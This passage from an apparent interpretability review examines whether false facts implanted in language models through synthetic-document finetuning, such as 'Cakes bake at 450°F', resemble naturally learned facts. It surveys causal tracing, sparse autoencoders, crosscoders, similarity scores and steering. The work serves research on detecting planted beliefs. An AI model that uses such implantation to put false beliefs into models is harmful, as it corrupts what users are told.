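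The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Average edit scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Across other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

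They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer could then override what the model accumulates at others. Hochman and colleagues offer the related explanation that the subject's activation has to go through several steps, so an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, wherever the fact is stored.

This weakens "same locus" as a criterion in one respect. Choosing which layer to edit by tracing the natural fact doesn't by itself make the implant natural, and a successful edit there isn't evidence that the model stored the original fact in that layer. A different locus also doesn't necessarily mean that the model will answer direct questions differently.

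These results don't show that location is irrelevant. Hase and colleagues scored edits on the original prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects, but not on multi-step implications, where freezing layers made such a difference for Feng and colleagues. A researcher can ignore the locus if the model only needs to say "450", but probably not if it needs to reason with 450°F as it would with a natural fact.

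Finding that a model retrieves two facts at the same layers and tokens isn't enough to show that it represents them in the same way. The activations there can still differ, for example because those for one fact also carry a signal that the claim is false.

The test is therefore most useful as a statistical comparison. A researcher can trace the implant, some implanted true facts and about 20 matched natural facts in the finetuned model, recording the effect at every layer for the subject's last token and the prompt's last token. These effects form a profile for each fact. The correlations between the natural facts' profiles provide a baseline for how closely the implant's profile should correlate with theirs if it is represented similarly.

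*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that the activation just before the answer can determine whether a model retrieves a learned fact, while patching at the subject had no effect. All the prompts should therefore have the same form. It also makes sense to include a few ROME edits as a check on the test. If their profiles look as natural as the others, the test is too coarse to tell whether an SDF implant is natural.

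## Comparing the sparse dictionary features that each fact activates

Tracing can show where a model retrieves a fact, but not what the activations there contain. To find out, researchers can break an activation into readable parts and check whether an implanted fact and a natural one share them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

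### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE works on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ sets most entries to zero and allows no negative ones. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list,

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each column dᵢ of W_dec is a dictionary feature, and zᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training minimises

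‖h − ĥ‖² + α · S(z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and S(z) is often the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). Many newer SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest strengths (TopK). BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

The dictionary has far more features than the activation h has numbers, so there are infinitely many ways to write h as a sum of features. The sparsity rule favours sums with few terms, and researchers hope that these terms correspond to concepts. To label a feature, they read the passages that activate it most strongly.

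### Counting shared features

Let A be the set of features active on an implanted claim and B the set active on a natural one, both recorded at the last token of similarly worded sentences. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose two claims each activate 40 features and share 24 of them. Together they activate 40 + 40 − 24 = 56 distinct features, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 24/56 ≈ 0.43.

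An overlap of 0.43 can only be interpreted against the natural baseline. Two random sets of 40 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would share about 0.1 features on average, so 0.43 is far above chance, but so is the overlap between almost any two English sentences. The implant is ordinary if matched natural facts average 0.45 with each other, but it stands out if they average 0.70 and rarely fall below 0.60.

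Features that are active on nearly everything can hide a difference between two claims. If 18 of the 24 shared features respond to things like the chat format or the end of a sentence, removing them leaves 22 features per claim and 6 in common, so J falls to 6/38 ≈ 0.16. The natural baseline then has to be recalculated in the same way. The index also gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strongly active one. A weighted version, Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ), avoids this, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of feature i for the two claims.

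Subject matter is harder to deal with. Two facts about cooking will share more features than a fact about golf and a fact about gravity, however the model learned them. One solution is to look at which features change between the version of a claim that the model accepts and the version it rejects:

Δz = z(accepted) − z(rejected).

Δz is the difference in feature activations between the 450°F and 350°F sentences for the cake implant, and between the sentences with boiling points of 100°C and 50°C for water. Most features for cakes and water should cancel in the subtraction, so the researcher can compare Δz across subjects. A feature that natural truths regularly activate but implants don't might reflect a real difference between them.

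### What the adversarial probe was detecting

SAEs can also help to interpret a direction that already separates implants from natural facts, such as a probe's direction w. The dot product w · dᵢ measures how closely feature i aligns with it. If e = h − ĥ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

w · h = w · b_dec + Σ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · e.

Each feature therefore changes the probe's score by its strength times its alignment, so even a closely aligned feature adds nothing to the score of a claim that doesn't activate it.

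To interpret their adversarial probe, Slocum and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means version to all 60 topics in their Llama 3.1 8B experiment. They then ranked an SAE's features by the size of their alignment with this version and read through the top 20. A positive alignment means that the feature points towards "true". The paper describes these six features in detail:

| Rank | Score | What activates the feature |
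|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.36 | False claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada |
| 4 | +0.34 | Being normal or typical, for example in discussions of statistical outliers |
| 5 | +0.33 | Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" |
| 6 | +0.31 | Traditional, cautious or responsible choices |
| 8 | −0.29 | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims |
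| 14 | −0.26 | Impossible what-if scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon |

One would expect any truth probe to include the feature for false geography and history. The researchers think the conspiracy feature appears because some implants resemble conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Western intelligence fabricated the Berlin Wall. Finetuning may have strengthened the resemblance by making these claims seem widely discussed as well as untrue.

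They take the what-if feature as a sign that the model may represent false implants somewhat like hypothetical scenarios, which would be a state halfway between belief and disbelief. But the examples also fit a simpler explanation. The feature may just respond to physical impossibilities, such as a snail crawling around the moon or, in one of their egregious claims, honeybees breaking the sound barrier.

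The two features for normal and cautious things are consistent with Slocum and colleagues' suspicion that the probe was detecting words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents. If they are right, part of the apparent signal of falsity came from how a language model writes when asked to defend an odd claim.

They also find the classification feature unsurprising, because the probe's task is to classify statements as true or false. The task doesn't fully explain the feature, though, because the true and false examples had the same multiple-choice format, and subtracting one average from the other should cancel that format out. The feature was probably more active on correct answers than on wrong ones.

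These alignments are too large to be accidents. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product is their cosine, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 with any given feature. But even the −0.36 feature accounts for only 13% of the direction's squared length. Alignment also doesn't show which features the implants activate. To find that out, one would have to compute zᵢ (w · dᵢ) for "Cakes bake at 450°F" and see which terms push the score towards "false".

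A researcher could also test the suspicion about wording by projecting the normal and cautious features out of w, then applying the remaining direction to topics left out of training. If that direction no longer detected false implants, the probe had been relying on those features.

### Choosing a dictionary

The SAE in that analysis was trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations on general text and chats, apparently without any implants. It therefore has no feature for a direction that only finetuning introduced, and would approximate that direction with old features or leave it in the error e. An implant could activate all the same features as a natural fact and still differ from it in e, which nobody examined. A simple check is to compare ‖e‖² / ‖h‖² for implants and natural facts.

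Training a new SAE on the finetuned model avoids this problem, but its features won't correspond one to one with those of the original model's SAE. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one dictionary for the two models together. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

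ĥ_original = b_original + Σ fⱼ dⱼ^original and ĥ_finetuned = b_finetuned + Σ fⱼ dⱼ^finetuned.

If dⱼ^original has almost no length while dⱼ^finetuned is long, the feature appears to exist only in the finetuned model.

That appearance can be false. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace the problem to the L1 penalty, which for each feature is

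fⱼ (‖dⱼ^original‖ + ‖dⱼ^finetuned‖).

This can produce two errors. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the original, and the penalty shrinks its direction in the original to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is exactly the same for two features with one direction each as for one feature with both directions.

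To catch these errors, the researchers take a feature that seems to belong only to the finetuned model and find the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β_original / β_finetuned should be near 0 if the feature is new and near 1 if both models use it equally. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction and on the error shows which of the two problems occurred.

They compared the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before and after chat training. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed this check. With BatchTopK, most such features passed. They also tested whether the features mattered by adding them to the original model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on the result. On the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat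 model closed 50% of the gap in predictions between the two models, compared with 6% for the other half.

One of the new features activates when a user states something false. Researchers can find this feature without implanting anything, so it would be a good one to check when a claim is given in the prompt and again after SDF has implanted the same claim.

A crosscoder can also miss a real difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this is common after narrow finetuning. A change that affects only a few tokens adds little to the reconstruction loss, so the crosscoder spends its limited number of active features on things that both models share. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that can differ between the models and add a loss term for the difference itself,

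‖(h_finetuned − h_original) − (W_finetuned − W_original) z_Δ‖²,

where z_Δ contains only the strengths of those reserved features. They also train the crosscoder on responses written by each model, which brings out what finetuning changed.

This version found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten finetuned models tested, while other crosscoders did so in four to six of them. In a model with the cake implant, a single feature accounted for most of the effect of finetuning. The words that activated it most included "cake", "temperature", "450", "butter" and "freezing". Adding the feature's direction to the original model made it endorse the 450°F claim, so the later layers could already use this direction before any SDF.

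A fact learned naturally might also produce its own feature. The researchers chose this feature because it differed between the two models, and learning any new fact has to change something. They did not check whether a model that learns a fact from ordinary text also gains such a feature. The feature represents baking in general as well as the false temperature, so it may largely be the constant bias towards baking that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes.

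Their null test is worth copying. They ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and scored each feature by the relative length of its two directions, where 0.5 means equal lengths. Every feature that was free to differ scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's features also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

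Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear label may not appear in a second training run.

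In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

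Unstable features are not just noise, however, because the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable features also summarised those of other SAEs well. Different runs seem to find much the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other features almost perfectly but found different directions within the plane from run to run.

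Retraining the SAE can change the Jaccard index J between two facts from 0 to 1, even though the activations haven't changed. Suppose the relevant parts of the two facts' activations lie in a plane, at 10° and 80°, and the SAE can use only one feature in that plane for each fact. If one training run produces features at 0° and 90°, the facts activate different features and J = 0. If another run produces features at 45° and 135°, both facts activate the 45° feature and J = 1.

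Feature overlap is only meaningful within a single sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher should therefore train SAEs with several seeds, calculate the implant's score and the natural baseline separately for each, and check whether the implant stands out in most of them.

Counting only stable features might leave out the features that distinguish the implant, because a feature for one baking claim would be active very rarely, and rare features are less stable on average. Comparing whole regions instead of single features doesn't help much either. The region spanned by the unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, so a comparison of regions would retain most of the activation and lose the readable labels.

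Better training may reduce the problem. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. The share of working features that met the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features stopped working, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 in one setting. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. A dictionary that small may have no feature for a given implanted fact.

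### How learning unfamiliar facts changes existing features

The natural baseline can shift too, because finetuning on new facts changes the features a model uses for old ones. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven equal-sized sets of question-and-answer pairs. The share of facts unknown to the original model ranged from 0 to 100% across the sets. The more unknown facts a model trained on, the worse it did on test questions, and longer training strengthened this effect.

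The researchers ran existing sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of each finetuned model and looked for features whose average strength rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. They repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only the features that ranked among the 1,000 largest changes every time. This left between 160 and 713 features in each direction (rising or falling), at most 2.2% of a dictionary.

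They then changed one feature at a time in the models trained only on unknown facts. In Llama, changing the best single feature raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, compared with 33.3% for the model trained only on known facts. Across the three models, 72% to 87% of the facts regained by changing the best features were ones that the model trained on known facts could also answer. Changing features with no trend mostly lowered accuracy. So part of the lost knowledge was still in the weights, and finetuning had made it harder to retrieve.

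The researchers measured the features on questions outside the training set, so the results describe old knowledge and don't show which features the new facts activate. The new facts were also true, numerous and varied, unlike a single false claim repeated in 40,000 documents. But if SDF has a similar effect, comparing an implanted fact with natural facts in the original model could make the implanted fact look unusual, even though natural facts in the finetuned model have changed in the same way.

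The study also shows that the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Ranking features by the difference between the two extreme models reproduced only 18% to 41% of the selection, and its top group left out five of the twelve features that worked best. A researcher who finds features active on natural facts but not on an implant should therefore test whether they affect the model's answers before treating them as important.

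### Implanted and natural facts side by side

None of these studies directly compares the features that matched implanted and natural facts activate. Slocum and colleagues interpreted a direction that separates false claims from true ones, Kassem and colleagues compared a model before and after finetuning, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues measured how new facts affect old ones. Their results suggest which features to examine, but they don't show whether "Cakes bake at 450°F" activates the same features as a natural fact of the same kind.

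The experiment would not be difficult. It needs a finetuned model with several false implants and several true ones, about 20 matched natural facts, and SAEs trained on that model's activations with a few different seeds. The SAEs' training text should cover the implants' subjects, or the dictionaries may have no features for them. As in the other tests, the true implants would help separate the effects of falsity from the effects of finetuning.

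Even if an implanted fact and a naturally learned one activate the same features, they could still differ in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features fail to reconstruct. In the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, this error accounted for slightly more of the chat model's behaviour over full responses than the features did. It would therefore make sense to train an adversarial probe on the error alone and see whether it can still distinguish implanted facts from naturally learned ones.

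## Measuring the overall geometry of the representations

A representational similarity score is a single number that measures how similar two sets of activations are in their overall arrangement. By contrast, a truth probe reads one direction in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into many directions. Researchers mostly use similarity scores to compare different networks, but they can also use them to compare a model before and after SDF, or an implanted fact with a natural one.

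### Three similarity scores

Suppose a researcher runs n statements through a model and stacks their activations at one layer into a matrix X, with one row per statement. A second matrix Y holds another model's activations for the same statements.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing neural networks, starts from K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of the activations for statements i and j, so K describes how the statements relate to one another within the first model. Linear CKA is

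CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts the average activation from every row of X and Y. The result is the cosine between the two centred matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares how two models represent the same set of statements. Within each model, the researcher measures how dissimilar the activations are for each pair of statements, often as one minus their Pearson correlation. The RSA score is the correlation between the two models' lists of dissimilarities, usually a rank correlation.

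Procrustes distance fits one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖_F,

where Q can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys such measures and lists the changes that leave each one unaffected. CKA stays the same if all the activations in one set are rotated together or multiplied by a common factor. Rotation does not affect Procrustes distance, but scaling does unless the researcher first brings both sets to the same size. RSA with Pearson correlation is affected by rotation but not by scaling.

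CKA also stays the same if finetuning adds one fixed vector to every activation, because centring removes it. Implants can produce an average shift of this kind, such as the baking trace that Minder and colleagues read from random web text. If the shift were identical on every statement, CKA would be exactly 1, even though someone with both models could work out what the finetuning was about.

### Why a before-and-after score misses a single fact

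The obvious way to use CKA is to run the same statements through the original model and the finetuned one and compare their representations. This measures how much the model changed overall, and it can miss a drastic change to one fact, so even a score of 0.99 doesn't show that the implant fitted in without disturbing anything. It also doesn't compare the implanted fact with natural facts.

Take n statements whose activations in the original model are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose finetuning replaces one of these vectors with a copy of another and leaves the rest alone. K is then the identity matrix. L is the identity matrix with two extra 1s, because the two merged statements now have a dot product of 1. Without centring, the score is

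tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL)) = n / √(n(n + 2)) = √(n / (n + 2)).

The score is 0.913 for n = 10 (0.917 with centring) and 0.999 for n = 1,000. It is almost perfect with a thousand statements even though the two statements cannot be distinguished at that token in any later layer. Adding more test statements makes this measurement less sensitive to the implant, although it normally makes a measurement more reliable.

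Procrustes distance behaves a little better, because in the same example it is √(4 − 2√2) ≈ 1.08 for any n. But real finetuning also moves the other statements slightly. If 1,000 of them each moved by 0.05 in unrelated directions, their shifts would add up to a distance of about 1.6 and hide the merged pair.

CKA also depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes outside the top ten principal components, the ten directions with the most variation. Suppose activations have variance 1 along each of ten directions and variance 0.1 along a truth direction. Deleting the truth direction would leave CKA at √(10/10.01) ≈ 0.9995, although a truth probe that relied on that direction would stop working.

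### Scoring one fact at a time

The dilution comes from averaging over all the statements, so the remedy is to score each statement separately. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, do this by comparing single rows of K and L:

PNKA(i) = cos(Kᵢ, Lᵢ).

Row Kᵢ lists how statement i relates to every statement in the first model, and Lᵢ does the same for the second. In the example, the row for the replaced vector changes from (1, 0, 0, …) to (1, 1, 0, …). That statement's score is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for any n, and unaffected statements score 1.

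The statement whose vector was copied also scores 0.707 because it has gained a close neighbour, although its own activation did not move. A low score therefore means that a statement's relations to other statements have changed, and the researcher has to look at the individual entries to see which ones.

Kolling and colleagues tried the measure on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. Earlier work had found CKA above 0.9 between the final hidden layers of such pairs, but on average 710 of 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed on most of the low-scoring images. Kolling and colleagues also applied the measure to word embeddings that researchers had altered to remove bias, and found that some of the debiasing methods had not changed the targeted words as expected. This is similar to checking an implant, although the changes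 were to word vectors rather than to facts in a language model.

A pointwise score still shows only that finetuning moved the representation of the cake claim, as any successful implant presumably would. A researcher could compare the representations of different facts within the finetuned model to find out whether the claim is now positioned relative to its neighbours as a natural fact is.

1. For each implant and about 20 matched natural facts, write statements that play the same roles: the accepted version, the rejected version, a negation of each, a paraphrase, and a few consequences. "An oven at 350°F is too cool for a cake" could be one of the consequences for the cake implant.
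2. Record the activations and subtract each fact's own average, which removes much of what is specific to cakes or to water.
3. Compute the matrix of dot products between the roles for each fact, and compare the implant's matrix with those of the natural facts.
4. Read the result against the natural baseline, and do the same for true implants.

CKA can do the comparison in step 3 because the rows of its two inputs need to correspond but don't have to come from the same sentences. With so few statements, though, its scores are seriously biased upward. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the dot-product matrices of two unrelated sets both look like the identity matrix. For two sets of n random vectors of length d, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), which is 0.999 for ten statements and the 8,192 numbers in a Llama 3.3 70B activation. Real activations are less spread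 out than random vectors, so the bias is probably smaller, but it can still make unrelated sets look alike.

Klabunde and colleagues point to a debiased estimate of HSIC for when there are fewer statements than dimensions. The researcher should also shuffle the roles of the statements about one fact and recompute the score. If pairing a paraphrase with a negation scores as highly as the correct pairing, the test isn't measuring anything useful.

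For true claims, one could compare the same fact in implanted and natural form. SDF can teach an older model about a real event that happened after its cutoff, and a newer model may have learned about the same event in pretraining. PNKA works for models whose activations have different lengths, so it can compare how the event relates to a common set of statements in each model. To use Procrustes distance, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) first reduces both sets of activations to the same number of dimensions. The two models will differ in many other ways, so facts that both learned naturally would serve as the baseline.

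### Low scores without a change in function

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the points in a set can greatly reduce its CKA with the original set, even if the move doesn't change the network's output.

Let X be a centred set of activations. Keep a fraction ρ of them, the subset S, where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction v. For ρ up to ½, as c grows, the CKA between the original and altered sets tends to

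[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] · √D,

where D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)² / Σλ², and the λs are the variances along the principal components. The same formula covers the case where one point ends up far from all the rest. With 10,000 points, D = 100 and an outlier of typical length, the limit is about 10/9,999, or 0.001. A single distant statement can therefore produce a score near zero when the other 9,999 have kept exactly the same arrangement.

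If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to v, the shift doesn't affect anything the network computes afterward. Transformers usually rescale activations before each step, so a very large shift would probably affect them, and the argument applies less exactly to language models.

Davari and colleagues tested the effect on a small image classifier by moving the activations for one class of images further from the others, in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA fell quickly towards zero, although the same linear classifier sorted both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much further.

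They then trained the classifier to produce whatever CKA values they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also produced charts of CKA values in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin, with accuracy still above 85%.

SDF could plausibly cause a milder version of this. If it moved all the baking statements in the same direction, CKA with the original model might drop noticeably, even if the relations among those statements stayed the same. A researcher who sees a drop should check whether leaving out the baking statements, or centring them separately, makes the drop disappear.

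Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a different construction for RSA in *Contravariance Theory*. Network A computes two features, f₁ and f₂. Network B computes M copies of f₁ and one copy of f₂, and its next layer divides the weight on f₁ equally among the copies. The two networks compute the same function, but as M grows, f₁ dominates the dissimilarities in network B, and the RSA score tends to a limit below 1.

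The same trick can bring CKA as close to zero as one likes. Let network A have m centred features that are mutually orthogonal and equally strong across the test statements, and let network B have M copies of one of them. Then

CKA = (M + m − 1) / √(m(M² + m − 1)),

which tends to 1/√m as M grows. With 100 features and 1,000 copies, it is 0.11. Making one feature about 32 times stronger, and reducing the next layer's weight on it by the same factor, gives the same result without any copying.

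These scores fall because the networks weight the same features differently. Yamins and Nayebi show that, under certain conditions, RSA avoids this problem if it counts each essential feature once, scaled to a standard length. The main difficulty with a large language model would be finding those features.

### How well the scores track behaviour

These constructions prove that similarity scores can fail to reflect how similarly networks function, but not that they usually do. The Representational Similarity benchmark (ReSi) measures how closely the scores track functional similarity in practice. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets. Each network has ten training runs that differ only in their random seeds, giving 45 pairs. For each similarity measure, the benchmark calculates the rank correlation between the pairs' scores and how closely the two networks in each pair match in accuracy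 or in outputs.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report the following correlations for two language models that classify the sentiment of sentences. A perfect measure would score 1. AD-CKA, their own variant, merges several layers of each network before comparing the networks.

| Measure | BERT, accuracy | SmolLM2, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
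| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. For BERT, the three standard measures were slightly negatively correlated with differences in accuracy. Results for image classifiers were mostly weaker, and for VGG19 the correlations were −0.20 for CKA and −0.35 for RSA. No measure does well across the whole benchmark. Since these scores predict so little about the behaviour of entire networks, it would be unwise to use them to infer how a model treats one fact.

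Large language models can also have similar activations while giving different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA between the models was 0.897 on problems that most of them got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right, though in mathematics similarity was higher on the easier problems. Pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar activations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

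One possible explanation for the high CKA on hard problems is that models spread their attention more evenly on them, which makes the activations more alike. Whatever the cause, high CKA here didn't indicate shared knowledge of the answers. Models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained models were (0.612). CKA also depended heavily on the layer. It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. A researcher who compared implanted and natural facts only in early layers could find high similarity just because the model was still processing the wording.

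Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, asked whether 16 models agree about which sentences are close together as well as about the broad layout. They used a weighted form of RSA,

Σ W ũ ṽ / √(Σ W ũ² · Σ W ṽ²),

where each sum runs over pairs of sentences, and ũ and ṽ are the ranks of a pair's dissimilarity in the two models, minus their weighted averages. W is 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough to include every pair, this is ordinary RSA.

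On ordinary web text, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 when each neighbourhood held 0.5% of the sentences. The gap was larger in an artificial example, where Wu and Khosla kept five clusters of points in place but shuffled the points within each one. Ordinary RSA was still 0.93, but the nearest-neighbour score was −0.16. Similarly, two models could agree that baking differs from golf but disagree about which baking claims belong together, and an implant changes the relations among the baking claims.

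None of this evidence comes from implanted facts. The ReSi results compare training runs, Usama and Chang used reasoning problems, and Wu and Khosla used natural and specially written sentences. Their low neighbourhood scores suggest that it would be hard to compare an event implanted in an older model with the same event learned naturally by a newer one. If ordinary sentences have mostly different close neighbours in separately trained models, the natural baseline for agreement will be low, and even an oddly placed implant could easily match it. Comparing facts within a single finetuned model avoids that problem.

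## Steering the model and comparing the responses

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes, dictionary features and similarity scores only describe them. A researcher can add the same vector while the model processes an implanted fact and while it processes natural ones, then compare how much its answers change. If the model stops asserting "Cakes bake at 450°F" under much weaker steering than "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", the later layers treat the two facts differently, even if every earlier test found no difference between them.

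As before, steering turns an activation h into h + αv. The usual way to choose v, described in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), is to pick a concept, which here can be truth, and compute a vector for it from contrasting examples.

No published study appears to have steered a model using matched implanted and natural facts and compared the responses, though existing work covers parts of the question. Slocum and colleagues and Sutradhar and Roger used other tests of the model's internals. Kassem and colleagues steered with a direction from the cake implant but had no natural fact to compare it with.

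### Running the comparison

1. Collect a few hundred natural statements on subjects unrelated to the implants. At one middle layer, compute the difference-of-means truth direction and reverse its sign, so that v = μ⁻ − μ⁺. Adding v pushes a true statement towards the false ones, and α = 1 covers the whole usual distance between the two groups.
2. Ask the finetuned model whether each test statement is true, and record z = log p("true") − log p("false"). The test statements are the false implants, some true implants, about 20 matched natural facts and some rejected falsehoods.
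3. Raise α from 0 in small steps and record z at each step. Stop before the model's writing becomes incoherent.
4. For each fact the model accepts, plot z and the probability of "true" against α. Note the slope (how fast z falls per unit of α) and the threshold (the α at which z reaches 0 and the answer flips).
5. Repeat with random directions of the same length as v.
6. Compare each implant's slope and threshold with the spread among the natural facts.

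The steering vector has to be fitted to natural facts only, because one fitted partly to the implanted facts would work better on them than on other facts.

Random directions are a weaker control than they seem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* points out that a random vector in thousands of dimensions may have almost no effect on what later layers compute, so nearly any direction taken from real activations will have a larger effect. As an alternative, the researchers took the difference between the activations at two random tokens of ordinary chat text. It makes sense to include both controls.

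The choice of layer also matters. For small α,

z(α) ≈ z(0) + α (g · v),

where g is the gradient of z with respect to the activation. The slope therefore depends on how the rest of the network responds from that point on. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that just before the output, g points in almost the same direction for every prompt with the same two possible answers. Steering there would give similar slopes for nearly all facts, however the model learned them. The rejected falsehoods help to detect this problem. If their slopes match those of the natural truths, the slope can't distinguish claims that the model accepts from claims that it rejects.

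### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose z starts at 4 for a typical natural fact and falls by 6 per unit of α. For implant A, it starts at 3 and falls at the same rate. For implant B, it starts at 4 and falls by 10 per unit. The table gives the probability of "true", counting only the two answers.

| α | Natural fact | Implant A | Implant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
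| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Slopes should be calculated from z, because the same change in z moves a probability further when it starts nearer to one half. At α = 0.5, z has fallen by 3 for both the natural fact and implant A, but the probability has dropped by 0.25 for the natural fact and by 0.45 for A. The model was less sure of A to begin with, so the drop in probability makes A look fragile.

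The thresholds are 0.67 for the natural fact, 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. The model's answer about B is more sensitive to the push than its answer about A, but the thresholds make the two look similar. If the slopes for 20 natural facts run from 4.5 to 7.8, A's slope is within that range and B's is above it. If the true implants also have slopes near 10, B's steep slope probably comes from the training rather than from B being false.

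### Equal recall with unequal access

Jang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a model can recall facts well and still retrieve them differently from another model. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

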